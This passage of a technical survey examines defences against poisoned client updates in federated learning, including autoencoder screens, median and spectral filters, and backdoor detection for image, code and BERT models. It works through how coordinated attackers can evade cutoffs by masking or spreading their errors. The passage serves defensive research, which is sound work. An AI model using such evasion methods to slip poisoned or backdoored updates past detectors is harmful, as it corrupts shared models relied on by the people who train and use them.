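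The server also uses KL annealing, because the reconstruction errors of these activation maps are so small that the usual weighting would lead to posterior collapse. It trains the CVAE for 20 epochs, keeping the weight of the KL term at 0 for the first ten and then raising it.

The experiments used 100 clients, 30 of them malicious, and the server drew 50 per round. One way of splitting the data used a Dirichlet distribution with α = 1. The other gave each client only two classes and amounts of data that ranged from several hundred images down to about 40. The results for MNIST with two classes per client are typical:

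| Attack | Attackers missed, FedCAM | Honest excluded, FedCAM | Attackers missed, FedCLEAN | Honest excluded, FedCLEAN | Accuracy, FedCAM | Accuracy, FedCLEAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.96% | – | 0.08% | 93.02% | 93.69% |
| Additive noise | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 92.09% | 84.92% |
| Same-value | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 93.97% | 92.78% |
| Sign-flipping | 50.60% | 47.12% | 0% | 0% | 11.29% | 92.19% |
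| Scaling | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 92.83% | 91.91% |

FedCLEAN caught every attacker across both datasets and both ways of splitting them. It excluded no honest clients during attacks and fewer than 1% when there was no attack. Undefended models ended at 10% to 19% accuracy under the same attacks.

The new cutoff probably explains the improvement only in the first row. Under sign-flipping, FedCAM missed about half of the attackers and excluded about half of the honest clients, which is no better than chance. Its reconstruction errors evidently didn't separate the two groups, so no cutoff could have told them apart. The improvement there must have come mainly from the new CVAE training. In the other three attacks, the mean rule already separated the groups perfectly.

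The accuracy figures are much less precise than the two decimal places suggest. Under additive noise, both screens excluded exactly the right clients, yet their models differed by seven percentage points. Ben Ghali and colleagues attribute such differences to the random allocation of data at the start of each experiment. If so, a lead of one or two points means little. (The text credits FedCLEAN with the highest accuracy in ten of the 20 tests, but the tables show it in only seven.)

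FL-CLEANER, the later version, adds backdoor tests, for which the server holds 500 images instead of 250. These results are less convincing, partly because the backdoor barely worked in some of the tests even without a defence, so a low attack success rate in those tests doesn't show that the screen works. On FashionMNIST, FLDetector, which predicts each client's next update from earlier ones, left the model more accurate than FL-CLEANER did.

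Backdoors can succeed even when data is very non-IID, although Ben Ghali and colleagues had left them out of FedCLEAN because they consider them very hard to plant in non-IID settings. They argue that an attacker with only a few classes may lack the data to train a robust backdoor, and that honest updates soon overwrite it. In *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* (2026), Kim, Cai and colleagues split CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, very unevenly (α = 0.1) among 20 clients, four of them malicious. Without a defence, all six backdoor attacks they tried succeeded more than 97% of the time. Harder backdoor tests on uneven data are therefore possible, and FL-CLEANER's tests don't show how its screen would perform in them.

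### How attackers can hide one another

In all of FedCLEAN's experiments, the attackers in a round used the same attack at the same strength, so their errors were similar. The gap rule and the mean rule both work well in this case. Suppose seven honest clients have errors from 1.0 to 1.6 and three attackers have errors of 8, 9 and 10. The mean is 3.61, which falls between the two groups. The gap rule's δ is 0.3 × 9 = 2.7, and the gap between 1.6 and 8 is 6.4. Both rules therefore drop only the three attackers.

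Now suppose two of the attackers have errors of 3 and the third has an error of 40. The mean rises to 5.51 and δ to 11.7. Both rules drop the attacker at 40 but accept the two at 3, although their errors are nearly twice the highest honest error. Statisticians call it *masking* when one outlier shifts the cutoff so far that others look normal.

An attacker who controls several clients can cause masking on purpose by sacrificing one of them. In this example, the gap rule is easier to evade than the mean rule. To hide two malicious clients with errors of 3, the third needs an error of about 15 under the mean rule but only 6 under the gap rule. An error of 6 makes the range 5, so δ is 1.5, slightly more than the gap of 1.4 between 1.6 and 3.

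FedCLEAN's sigmoid caps activations at 1, which limits how far one client can stretch the range, but the problem remains because honest errors are tiny on this scale. If they are around 0.001 and the sacrificed client's error reaches 0.25, δ is about 0.075, and another attacker can pass with an error about 75 times the honest level.

Attackers could also spread out their errors to fill the gap. Suppose that six honest clients have errors between 1.0 and 1.5 and four attackers have errors of 26, 51, 76 and 101. The range is 100, so δ is 30. No gap is wider than 25, so the server accepts all ten clients. The mean rule would have dropped three of the four attackers. The attackers need only rough control over their errors, which they could get by varying the strength of the attack. With λ = 0.3, this strategy always works for four attackers with evenly spaced errors, as long as those errors can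 go high enough.

A more worrying failure is possible when an attacker has the lowest error. The published algorithm always accepts the client with the lowest error and stops at the first wide gap, wherever that is. If nine honest clients have errors from 1.0 to 1.8 and one attacker has an error of 0.1, the first gap is 0.9, which exceeds the δ of 0.51. The server then accepts only the attacker, whose update becomes the new model without any enlargement. Achieving such a low error would be difficult without access to the server's CVAE, and the attacker's model would have to behave normally on the server's images, though a backdoored model might well do so. A developer could prevent this failure by requiring the accepted group to contain at least half of the clients.

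### Cutoffs based on the standard deviation

Another common cutoff is the mean plus some multiple $k$ of the standard deviation. Hallaji and colleagues use the mean and standard deviation of the clients' errors in this way for FedNIA. They justify the form of the cutoff with Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution: the share of values that lie at least $k$ standard deviations above the mean is at most

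$$\frac{1}{1+k^2}$$

They add that this does not prove that every client above the cutoff is malicious.

The inequality also limits how many attackers the cutoff can catch, because it applies to the errors in the round itself. With $k=2$, at most one fifth of the clients can be above the cutoff. If 30% are attackers, at least a third of the attackers get through, however extreme their errors. In the example with attackers at 8, 9 and 10, the standard deviation is about 3.6 and the cutoff about 10.7, so all three pass. To exclude 30% of the clients, the server would have to choose $k$ below about 1.5, which would exclude more honest clients in rounds without attackers.

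*Multiple Outliers in Small Samples* (2016) describes the same effect. An outlier's *z-score*, its distance from the mean in standard deviations, has a maximum that depends only on the sample size and the number of outliers, and that falls as outliers are added. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (2017) explains that even a single outlier can be missed because it shifts the mean towards itself and inflates the standard deviation used to detect it.

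### Cutoffs based on the median

*Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* replaces the mean with the median and the standard deviation with the *median absolute deviation* (MAD). To compute the MAD, the server finds each error's distance from the median error, then takes the median of those distances. A single outlier can shift the mean by any amount if it is extreme enough, but the median and the MAD can tolerate outliers in almost 50% of the values.

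When the attackers' errors are 3, 3 and 40, the median of all ten errors is 1.45 and the MAD is 0.30. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation for normally distributed data, gives 0.44. A cutoff 2.03 of these units above the median is about 2.35, so the server drops all three attackers and keeps all seven honest clients. Raising the largest error from 40 to 4,000 wouldn't change the cutoff.

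| Errors of the ten clients | Above the mean | Above the mean plus 2 standard deviations | Gap rule, λ = 0.3 | Above the median plus 2.03 scaled MADs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 1.9, all honest | Drops five honest clients | Drops nobody | Drops nobody | Drops nobody |
| 1.0 to 1.6 honest; attackers at 8, 9 and 10 | Drops all three attackers | Drops nobody | Drops all three attackers | Drops all three attackers |
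| 1.0 to 1.6 honest; attackers at 3, 3 and 40 | Drops only the attacker at 40 | Drops only the attacker at 40 | Drops only the attacker at 40 | Drops all three attackers |

The median rule has drawbacks too. If the two clients at 3 were honest but had unusual data, it would still drop them, while the gap rule would accept them. We cannot tell from the errors alone whether such clients are honest or malicious. The median and the MAD are also less precise than the mean and the standard deviation when the data is normally distributed and free of outliers, so the cutoff fluctuates more when there are few clients per round.

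Some recent screens apply this kind of cutoff to other scores. *TinyGuard* (2026) summarises each update in a few statistics, such as the share of coordinates close to zero, and measures how far this summary is from the typical one. It flags clients whose distance exceeds the median by more than a chosen multiple of the MAD.

Kim and colleagues calibrated the multiple for their screen, SURA, which doesn't use an autoencoder. The server takes each client's model, trains it for 12 steps to do *worse* on ten clean images, and records how much the loss rises. A backdoored model's loss tends to rise more. To set the multiple, they ran the system with honest clients only, chose the value that 98% of the scores stayed below, and kept it fixed. This gave the 2.03 used in the examples above. For normally distributed scores, it would have been 2.05.

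On the uneven CIFAR-100 data, SURA caught 95.2% of the malicious updates and excluded 1.65% of the honest ones, close to the 2% calibration target. Over 100 rounds with 16 honest clients each, that is about 26 wrongly excluded updates, compared with about 800 for a rule that drops half of the honest clients. About 19 of the 400 malicious updates got through, but the average attack success rate was only 0.53%, compared with 0.29% when the server knew and removed all the attackers. Missing an occasional backdoor update is evidently less serious than missing a Byzantine one, at least when the defence catches the attacker's next few updates.

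Kim and colleagues then moved SURA to CIFAR-10 and a different network without recalibrating it, and the average attack success rate rose to 26.13%. That was still the lowest rate among the three unlearning-based screens they compared, one of which used 500 clean images. The experiment changed the data and the network together, so it doesn't show whether the cutoff was wrong for the new setting or the scores separated the clients less well. Recalibrating requires new runs in which every client is known to be honest, and a developer can simulate these only with data that resembles the clients' own.

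## Filtering one round of updates by their main direction of variation

The autoencoder screens need a trained detector, and the server has difficulty setting their cutoffs well without clean data or clean rounds. A spectral filter needs no training because it only compares the updates of a single round with each other. But the server has to decide beforehand how many attackers to expect, how much honest updates may vary, or both.

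### From poisoned images to client updates

The method began as a way to clean training data. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, consider a developer who trains an image classifier on data from outside sources, some of which carries a backdoor. They train a network on all the data and record the values of a late hidden layer for every image with a given label. From these values they compute a spectral score for each image, in the same way as for updates. They delete the images with the highest scores and train again from scratch. If up to 250 images may be poisoned, they delete 375 to leave a margin for error.

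On CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, 250 poisoned images were enough to make the network misclassify about 90% of the test images that carried the trigger. After filtering and retraining, the misclassification rate was within 1% of that of a network trained on clean data. The poisoning was clearly visible in the singular values. When the images labelled "cat" included backdoored cars, the largest singular value rose from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second largest rose only from 892 to 1,031.

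The same computation on the raw pixels failed, because ordinary differences between images were much larger than the trigger. Tran and colleagues suggest that a network amplifies the trigger in its hidden layers because the trigger is such a good clue to the label. This leaves some doubt about client updates, which are weights and not hidden-layer values. (The original use continues too: *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the procedure to poisoned training data for models of program code.)

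Tolpegin and colleagues applied PCA to client updates in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020). Their attackers relabelled the images of one class as another. The server collects changes only in the weights attached to the suspected class's output unit over many rounds, rescales them and plots the first two principal components. On CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, malicious updates formed a visibly separate cluster even when only 2% of clients were malicious. Pooling about 190 rounds helps because a single round may contain one malicious update or none. The method has no automatic cutoff, so someone has to inspect a plot for each class.

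The theory comes from robust statistics. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) estimates the mean of high-dimensional data in which a constant fraction of the points may be arbitrary. Earlier algorithms for this problem ran in polynomial time but needed too much data and computation to be useful. Filtering is based on the idea that if the covariance matrix has no large eigenvalue, the average is close to the true mean, as the survey *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) explains.

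### Divide-and-conquer

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, turned this into a screen for federated learning, divide-and-conquer (DnC). In each round the server receives $n$ updates with $d$ coordinates each and assumes that at most $m$ of them are malicious. It then proceeds as follows:

1. It draws $b$ of the $d$ coordinates at random and keeps only these for each update.
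2. It subtracts the mean of the shortened updates from each of them.
3. It computes the top right singular vector $v$ of the resulting $n\times b$ matrix.
4. It scores each client by the squared projection of its centred update on $v$.
5. It discards the $c\cdot m$ clients with the highest scores and notes who is left.
6. It repeats steps 1 to 5 with new random coordinates, a set number of times.
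7. It averages the full updates of the clients that survived every repetition.

The *filtering fraction* $c$ controls how many clients the server discards for each attacker it expects. The experiments on IID data used $c=1$, $b=10{,}000$ and a single repetition, so they did not test steps 6 and 7. With $c=1$, the server discards only as many clients as it expects attackers, without the margin that Tran and colleagues leave.

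With 50 clients and $m=10$, the server discards ten clients every round. If nobody is attacking, it loses 20% of the honest updates, which is better than the nearly 50% that FedCAM's mean rule excluded. If 15 clients are attacking, at least five get through. More repetitions make the filter stricter. If the server independently discarded ten clients for each of five random samples, only about 16 of the 50 would survive all five. In practice the discarded groups would overlap, because a client that stands out in one sample of coordinates usually stands out in others.

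The value of $m$ is harder to choose when the server draws only some of the clients in each round. If ten of 50 clients are attackers and the server draws ten clients per round, a round contains two attackers on average, but nearly a third of rounds contain three or more.

### When the main direction gives the attackers away

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr take their guarantee from Tran and colleagues. Let ε be the attackers' share of the updates, Δ the difference between the average malicious update and the average honest one, and σ² an upper limit on the variance within either group along any direction. The filter can separate the groups if

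$$\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

A short calculation shows why. Along a direction $u$ of length 1, the variance of all the updates together is at most

$$\sigma^2+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)(u\cdot\Delta)^2$$

In directions perpendicular to Δ, the second term is zero and the variance is at most σ². Along Δ, the gap between the groups alone contributes $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$, which is at least $6(1-\varepsilon)\sigma^2$ under the condition. This is more than 3σ² when attackers are a minority, so the top direction $v$ must have a component along Δ. Combining the two bounds gives $(v\cdot\Delta)^2>4\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, so the two group means are more than $2\sigma/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ apart along $v$. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a share ε of either group lies $\sigma/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ or further from its own mean, so the groups barely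 overlap along $v$.

The attackers' updates also shift the common mean towards them, so a few attackers may score lower than some honest clients even when the condition holds.

A smaller group of attackers has to be further away before the condition guarantees anything. The required distance is 5.5σ for 20% attackers, 11σ for 5% and 24.5σ for 1%. But a smaller group has less weight in the average. Attackers who stay just inside the limit shift the average by at most $\sqrt{6\varepsilon}\,\sigma$, even if the filter misses all of them. That is 1.1σ for 20% attackers, 0.55σ for 5% and 0.24σ for 1%.

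Shejwalkar and Houmansadr conclude that an attack on accuracy either gets caught or does little harm, and their measurements mostly support this. On CIFAR-10, the filter removed the malicious updates of every attack except one tailored to DnC, whose updates got through only because they were close to the honest ones. On MNIST, one attack partly got through even though its updates were far from the honest ones, but it barely reduced the model's accuracy. They suspect the attack pushed in an ineffective direction. If so, distance from the honest updates is only a rough guide to harm, as with the backdoor in the linear text classifier.

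### Results with even and uneven data

The table shows the largest drop in accuracy, in percentage points, that any of the paper's untargeted attacks caused when 20% of clients were malicious and knew the honest clients' updates. The column for earlier defences takes the smallest drop among those defences for each attack, then reports the largest of these. Purchase is a dataset of shopping records.

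| IID dataset and model | Accuracy without attack | Largest drop, DnC | Largest drop, best earlier defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 67.6% | 6.1 | 36.8 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 75.5% | 6.3 | 32.5 |
| Purchase | 92.0% | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| MNIST | 96.2% | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet, 10 of 50 clients per round | 64.6% | 3.4 | 14.0 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11, 10 of 50 clients per round | 72.1% | 4.1 | 8.7 |

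DnC made a large difference on CIFAR-10 and a small one on the easier datasets. The comparison seems fair, since the figures for DnC include the attack tailored to it, and most of the earlier defences faced tailored attacks too. The abstract's claim that DnC is 2.5 to 12 times more resilient is harder to reconstruct, because the ratio between the two drops ranges from 1.3 to 6 in the first four rows.

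On the non-IID FEMNIST data, accuracy with DnC depended on what the attackers knew. It was 86.6% without an attack and fell to 7.3% when attackers knew the honest clients' updates. When they had only their own data, it fell to 73.9%, which was still better than the 66.4% of Krum, the best earlier defence in that setting. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr explain that honest updates on FEMNIST don't point in a single direction. This makes σ² large in the condition above, so attackers can move their updates much further from the honest ones before the filter is sure to separate them.

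They also tried averaging small random groups of updates before filtering, as Karimireddy and colleagues had proposed for uneven data. This made DnC much worse, and even attackers who had only their own data could reduce accuracy by 79 points. If 20% of clients are attackers, about 36% of random pairs contain a malicious update.

### Filtering until the variance is normal

DnC discards a fixed number of clients, even when no update looks suspicious. *Iterated filtering* removes updates only until the rest pass a test. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) describes a common version. The server computes the largest eigenvalue of the updates' covariance matrix, which is their variance along the main direction. If this is below a bound Γ, the server averages the updates and ends the round. Otherwise it removes updates at random, with a probability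 proportional to their distance from the mean along that direction, scaled so that the furthest update is always removed. It then recomputes the mean, the eigenvalue and the direction from the remaining updates and checks the bound again.

For example, a server with Γ = 9 might receive 16 honest updates with a variance of about 1 in every direction, two outliers at a distance of 20 along one axis, and two at a distance of 12 along another. The largest eigenvalue is about 37, and its direction almost coincides with the first axis. If the server removes the two outliers there, the largest eigenvalue of the remaining 18 updates is about 15, now along the second axis, so the server removes the other two outliers. The variance then falls to about 1 and the server stops. Without outliers, it would have stopped at the first test and kept every update.

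Filtering once along one direction lacks the guarantee of the iterated method, because outliers can lie in several directions. DnC's repetitions don't restore that guarantee, since each one starts again from all the clients.

### The error guarantee

The guarantee follows from a relation between the harm that attackers do to the average and the variance that they add. If a share ε of the updates shifts the average by δ, these updates must lie about δ/ε from the honest mean. That adds roughly

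$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{\delta}{\varepsilon}\right)^2=\frac{\delta^2}{\varepsilon}$$

to the variance in that direction. If no direction has a variance above Γ when the filter stops, then δ is at most about $\sqrt{\varepsilon\,\Gamma}$. With Γ = 9σ², this is 0.95σ for 10% attackers and 0.3σ for 1%. The full proofs also have to account for honest updates that the filter removes by mistake, which changes the constants but not the dependence on $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2022) states the relation in its general form, and Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia (2020), in *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability*, prove that iterated filtering achieves the optimal error if one assumes only that the honest data has a finite covariance.

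No method can improve on an error of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ without further assumptions. Honest updates with variance σ² can include a genuine group, made up of a share ε of the clients, at a distance of $\sigma/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ from the rest. A few hospitals with an unusual group of patients might produce such updates. This group shifts the average by $\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\sigma$. Attackers could send the same updates, and the server could not tell from the updates alone whether to include them. For 4% of clients, the distance is 5σ and the unavoidable error is 0.2σ. If honest updates have tails as thin as a Gaussian's and the server knows their covariance, such distant groups are implausible and the error can be of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$. Ignoring constants, this is about 0.02σ instead of 0.1σ for 1% attackers.

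Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, compare the worst-case errors:

| Method | Worst-case error, up to constants and logarithms |
|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median, trimmed mean, geometric median | $\sqrt{\varepsilon d}\;\sigma$ |
| Iterated filtering | $\sqrt{\varepsilon}\;\sigma$ |

The extra factor of $\sqrt{d}$ arises because a coordinate-wise method lets attackers shift every coordinate by about $\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\sigma$. By Pythagoras's theorem, $d$ such shifts add up to $\sqrt{\varepsilon d}\,\sigma$, which is a thousand times larger for a model with a million weights. The geometric median's bound in the first section has no explicit $d$, but it depends on $r$, the honest updates' distance from their centre, which is about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ if updates have variance $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate. The penalty for using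 a median therefore reaches the full $\sqrt{d}$ only if honest updates vary about equally in all directions, and is smaller if most of their variation lies along a few.

### What the server has to know

Iterated filtering requires a value for the honest variance σ², since Γ is a multiple of it. According to Choudhary and colleagues, the multiples in use range from $\sqrt{20}$ (about 4.5) to 9, and any method with a guarantee must assume at least an upper limit on the variance. They suggest estimating it from a small set of clean samples. The server removes honest clients in every round if Γ is too low, and gives attackers room to shift the average if it is too high.

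In federated learning, the honest variance is hard to estimate without clients' data. It depends on how uneven that data is, and it usually changes during training. A server that underestimates it by a factor of ten would use a Γ below the true honest variance and remove honest clients until the remaining updates varied as little as it expected. DnC avoids this problem because it needs only $m$, but it cannot recognise a clean round.

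### The cost of finding the main direction

For a model with a million weights, the covariance matrix has a million rows and a million columns, and takes up 4 terabytes at four bytes per entry. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr say that a spectral computation takes on the order of $d^3$ operations, and give this as a reason for sampling 10,000 coordinates.

With few clients, the server doesn't need this matrix at all. Let $C$ be the $n\times d$ matrix of centred updates. The covariance matrix is $C^\top C$ divided by $n$, but the much smaller matrix $CC^\top$ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as $C^\top C$. Its entries are the dot products between pairs of clients' centred updates, so it has only $n$ rows and $n$ columns. If $a$ is its top eigenvector, of length 1, with eigenvalue λ, then multiplying $CC^\top a=\lambda a$ by $C^\top$ gives

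$$C^\top C\,(C^\top a)=\lambda\,(C^\top a)$$

The top direction of the updates is therefore $v=C^\top a/\sqrt{\lambda}$, and the projections of the updates onto it are $Cv=\sqrt{\lambda}\,a$. Client $i$'s score is then $\lambda a_i^2$, which the server can calculate without computing $v$.

Building the small matrix takes about $n^2d$ multiplications, or 2.5 billion for 50 clients and a million weights, a modest amount of work for an ordinary computer. Finding its eigenvectors takes on the order of $n^3$ operations, or 125,000 for 50 clients. The dot products only have to be computed once for iterated filtering, because removing a client means deleting its row and column and centring the rest again.

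Choudhary and colleagues give the general running time as the smaller of $n^2d$ and $d^3$, up to logarithmic factors, and argue that this bottleneck affects any aggregator whose error has no factor of $\sqrt{d}$. It is an obstacle when $n$ is also large, as it may be in centralised training on many examples. Some implementations avoid it by cutting the vectors into chunks of about 1,000 coordinates and filtering each chunk separately, but Choudhary and colleagues showed that this brings the factor of $\sqrt{d}$ back into the worst-case error. With 50 or 100 clients per round, the small matrix makes chunks unnecessary.

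It also means DnC does not need random sampling to save computation. The sampling might still help by hiding from attackers which coordinates the server will examine, but it can miss a change to only a few weights, just as the VAE screen's surrogate vectors can.

Random *projection* is a safer way to shorten updates. Each coordinate of the short vector is a random mixture of all the original ones, so the lengths of the updates and the distances between them stay about the same whichever coordinates were changed. *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning* (2026) uses a projection matrix of mostly zeros, runs an existing robust aggregation rule on the short vectors and applies the resulting client weights to the full updates. If the short vectors are short enough, the server's work grows in proportion to $nd$, the same order as the work of reading the updates.

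### Spectral defences of 2025 and 2026

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) left open whether a simple method could achieve the optimal error with computation that grows linearly with the size of the updates. Lee and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the chunking paper, propose RandEigen as an answer. It is iterated filtering with two changes. The server first shortens the updates by random projection, so it needs no chunks. It also doesn't need the variance of the honest updates, because it stops filtering when the largest eigenvalue hardly changes from one pass to the next. Filtering also stops after $2n\varepsilon$ passes, or once at most a fraction $1-5\varepsilon$ of the updates remains.

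The experiments compared it with chunked filtering when 20% of clients were malicious. Against the attack from Choudhary and colleagues' paper, which exploits the chunks, the difference was dramatic:

| Task | Accuracy, chunked filtering | Accuracy, RandEigen |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 9.8% | 93.4% |
| FashionMNIST | 10.1% | 76.8% |
| Sentiment of film reviews (the language model BERT) | 43.7% | 92.7% |

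The two methods did about equally well against the other attacks. In the image experiments, with 100 clients, RandEigen took between 2 and 3 seconds per round, while chunked filtering took between 31 and 42. Without an attack, RandEigen reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points compared with plain averaging. These are the best results among the recent spectral methods, and they held when up to about 33% of clients were attackers.

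The speed-up is less impressive than it looks because it is measured against the chunked version, which builds a 1,000 × 1,000 covariance matrix for every chunk. RandEigen projects the image models' roughly 260,000 weights onto at least 1,250 dimensions, which takes about 33 billion multiplications for 100 clients, compared with 2.6 billion for the exact $n\times n$ matrix. Random projection saves computation only when there are more clients than projected dimensions.

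The proof also promises less than the experiments deliver. It assumes fewer than 1/12 attackers and limits the expected error to

$$\sqrt{20}\left(\frac{2}{\varepsilon}+2\right)\sigma$$

This bound doesn't depend on $d$, but it grows as attackers become rarer, whereas the bound for ordinary iterated filtering shrinks. It is about 116σ when 1/12 of clients are attackers and about 900σ when 1% are. For the image models, $\sqrt{\varepsilon d}$ is only about 50 at 1% attackers, so the formula for a coordinate-wise median would give a lower figure unless its constants are large. Lee and colleagues call their bound near-optimal, but this is true only if ε is treated as a constant.

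Because the algorithm doesn't use the variance of honest updates, it also removes honest updates in rounds without attackers. It can't compare two eigenvalues until it has made one pass, so it always removes at least one update. If 100 honest updates have normally distributed projections, the first pass removes about 29 of them. When 20% of clients are attackers, the rule that should prevent excessive removals has no effect, because $1-5\varepsilon$ is then zero.

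Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *SpectralKrum*, tested spectral methods on much more uneven data. They split CIFAR-10 among 100 clients with α = 0.1 and drew ten clients per round, two of them malicious. Their method, SpectralKrum, applies PCA to the averages of up to 50 past rounds, selects updates with Krum inside the resulting subspace and drops those that lie too far outside it. This last step is a reconstruction screen as described in the second section, with PCA in place of the autoencoder. They compared it with a version of DnC that may differ from the original, and with Multi-Krum, which averages several updates that Krum ranks highly. Accuracies are averaged over all training rounds, so they are lower than final accuracies would be.

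| Rule | Average over all tests | No attack | Worst of six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric median | 53.1% | 57.8% | 39.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 52.4% | 55.2% | 45.2% |
| DnC variant | 50.9% | 51.6% | 49.8% |
| Multi-Krum | 50.4% | 51.7% | 47.5% |
| SpectralKrum | 46.4% | 44.5% | 39.0% |
| Krum | 26.4% | 26.8% | 26.4% |

The geometric median had the best average, but the DnC variant had the best worst case and varied by less than two points across all the tests. With no attack, the DnC variant scored about six points lower than the geometric median. The choice between them depends on how likely the server's owner thinks a well-designed attack is. The tests used one small network and one dataset, so the ranking could easily change with another network or dataset.

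SpectralKrum did poorly even without attackers, probably because its cutoff comes from past averages. Much of the variation between clients cancels out in those averages, so many honest individual updates probably exceed the cutoff. SpectralKrum was also the slowest method, taking 1.3 seconds per round on a model of only about 10,000 weights, compared with 0.17 seconds for the DnC variant and 0.08 for the geometric median. Tripathi and colleagues conclude that spectral defences help when an attack adds variation outside the honest subspace, but give no advantage when malicious updates lie within it.

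*Spectral Sentinel* (Mishra, 2025) uses all the eigenvalues instead of only the largest. When updates differ only by random noise, their eigenvalues fall within a band predicted by the Marchenko–Pastur law. For 50 updates with noise of variance σ² in each of their 10,000 coordinates, the scatter along the main direction should hardly exceed $(\sqrt{10{,}000}+\sqrt{50})^2\sigma^2$, or about 11,500σ². The server could treat anything well above this as suspicious, so it would not need clean rounds to set a cutoff.

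Mishra argues that most of the eigenvalues of honest updates follow this law even with non-IID data, while attacks show up in the tail. That seems optimistic for clients that fall into groups. If the 50 honest clients formed two equal groups with different classes, and the groups' average updates were 30σ apart, the largest eigenvalue would be nearly twice the limit. That distance is less than a third of the length of the noise in a single update, so the groups would not have to be very different.

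Clients can also run this kind of filter themselves. In Zheng, Xie and colleagues' *PROFL* (2026), each client filters the gradients of its own training examples along their dominant direction to limit the effect of corrupted records. This protects an honest client from bad data, but a malicious client can skip the filter.

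## Reconstruction and prediction screens without a VAE, and how the results compare

A reconstruction screen needs a model that reproduces honest updates better than malicious ones, but that model doesn't have to be a VAE. Some defences use a plain autoencoder. Others look for a small dataset that would explain an update, or predict a client's update from its earlier ones.

### What the variational part adds

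Unlike a plain autoencoder, a VAE has a KL term, random codes and sometimes a learned variance for each output. A screen that scores clients by reconstruction error uses none of these directly, so they can improve the screen only by changing what the network learns.

For linear networks, a VAE differs from a plain autoencoder mainly by shrinking its reconstructions towards the mean, which adds some error for distant updates. This probably helps little against the scaling attack, because real updates never lie entirely within the learned subspace. If an attacker multiplies an update by 100, the squared length of the part outside the subspace grows by a factor of 10,000, so a plain autoencoder's reconstruction error should also expose the attack.

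The KL term may matter more for nonlinear networks. It limits how much information the latent code can carry, which makes it harder for a network with many latent dimensions to copy its input. Using fewer latent units can have a similar effect in a plain autoencoder.

Neither An and Cho's comparison nor Li and colleagues' switch from an autoencoder to a VAE isolates the effect of the variational part, because other things differed too. To isolate it, someone would have to train both kinds of network with the same layers on the same updates, which would take little compute.

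### Autoencoders alongside other checks

Wan, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *A Four-Pronged Defense Against Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, use a plain autoencoder to repair suspicious updates instead of excluding them. Each round has four steps:

1. The server favours clients whose updates it has mostly accepted, both overall and in their latest ten appearances.
2. It rejects every client whose update points in nearly the same direction as another client's (a cosine similarity above 0.8), because cooperating attackers often send near-identical updates.
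3. It runs a spectral filter on the remaining updates, scaled to equal length, and splits the clients into two groups by score. It drops the group with the higher scores only if the two groups' average directions differ enough, so a clean round can pass intact.
4. It passes the survivors through the autoencoder, splits them into two groups by reconstruction error, and replaces the updates in the group with larger errors by their reconstructions.

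The autoencoder takes only the weights between the last two layers as input and trains on updates the server accepted earlier. The server therefore needs no clean dataset, but any malicious update it accepted becomes training data.

Wan and colleagues removed one step at a time in tests on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, 15 of them malicious. The table shows the final accuracy under four attacks. "A Little Is Enough" adds noise small enough to pass for ordinary variation between clients, and inner product manipulation reverses an honest update.

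| Version | A Little Is Enough | Inner product manipulation | Label flipping | Sign-flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four steps | 73.4% | 74.0% | 74.3% | 73.4% |
| Without the similarity check | 68.6% | 71.7% | 73.9% | 73.3% |
| Without the spectral filter | 72.3% | 72.4% | 63.8% | 68.0% |
| Without the autoencoder | 71.4% | 72.6% | 71.9% | 71.4% |

Removing the spectral filter lowered performance by up to 10.5 percentage points, and removing the autoencoder lowered it by between 1.4 and 2.4. The paper's text gives 3.01 as the upper figure for the autoencoder, but its table doesn't support this. The autoencoder mattered slightly more than the filter only under "A Little Is Enough", where the malicious updates are close to honest ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the autoencoder because it received only the updates that the filter had let through, so the results don't show how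 well it would screen updates on its own.

The similarity check rejects both members of a matching pair, so an attacker who knows an honest client's update can get that client rejected by copying it. The tests don't cover this attack, though the attackers in the paper may know honest clients' updates.

In *Federated Learning with Anomaly Detection via Gradient and Reconstruction Analysis* (Alsulaimawi, 2024), each client trains an autoencoder on its own data, rather than on model updates, and computes the reconstruction error. The method flags a client as anomalous if this error or the norm of its gradient is unusually large. On CIFAR-10, the combined criteria reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.74 for PCA and 0.65 for a convolutional autoencoder.

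These figures are weak evidence. The paper labels two of its performance curves "hypothetical", and the design relies on clients, even malicious ones, to report their own errors. The published algorithm also trains each autoencoder on the same data it then scores, so a client with poisoned images would train its autoencoder to reproduce them. Label flipping wouldn't affect the reconstruction error, because it doesn't change the images.

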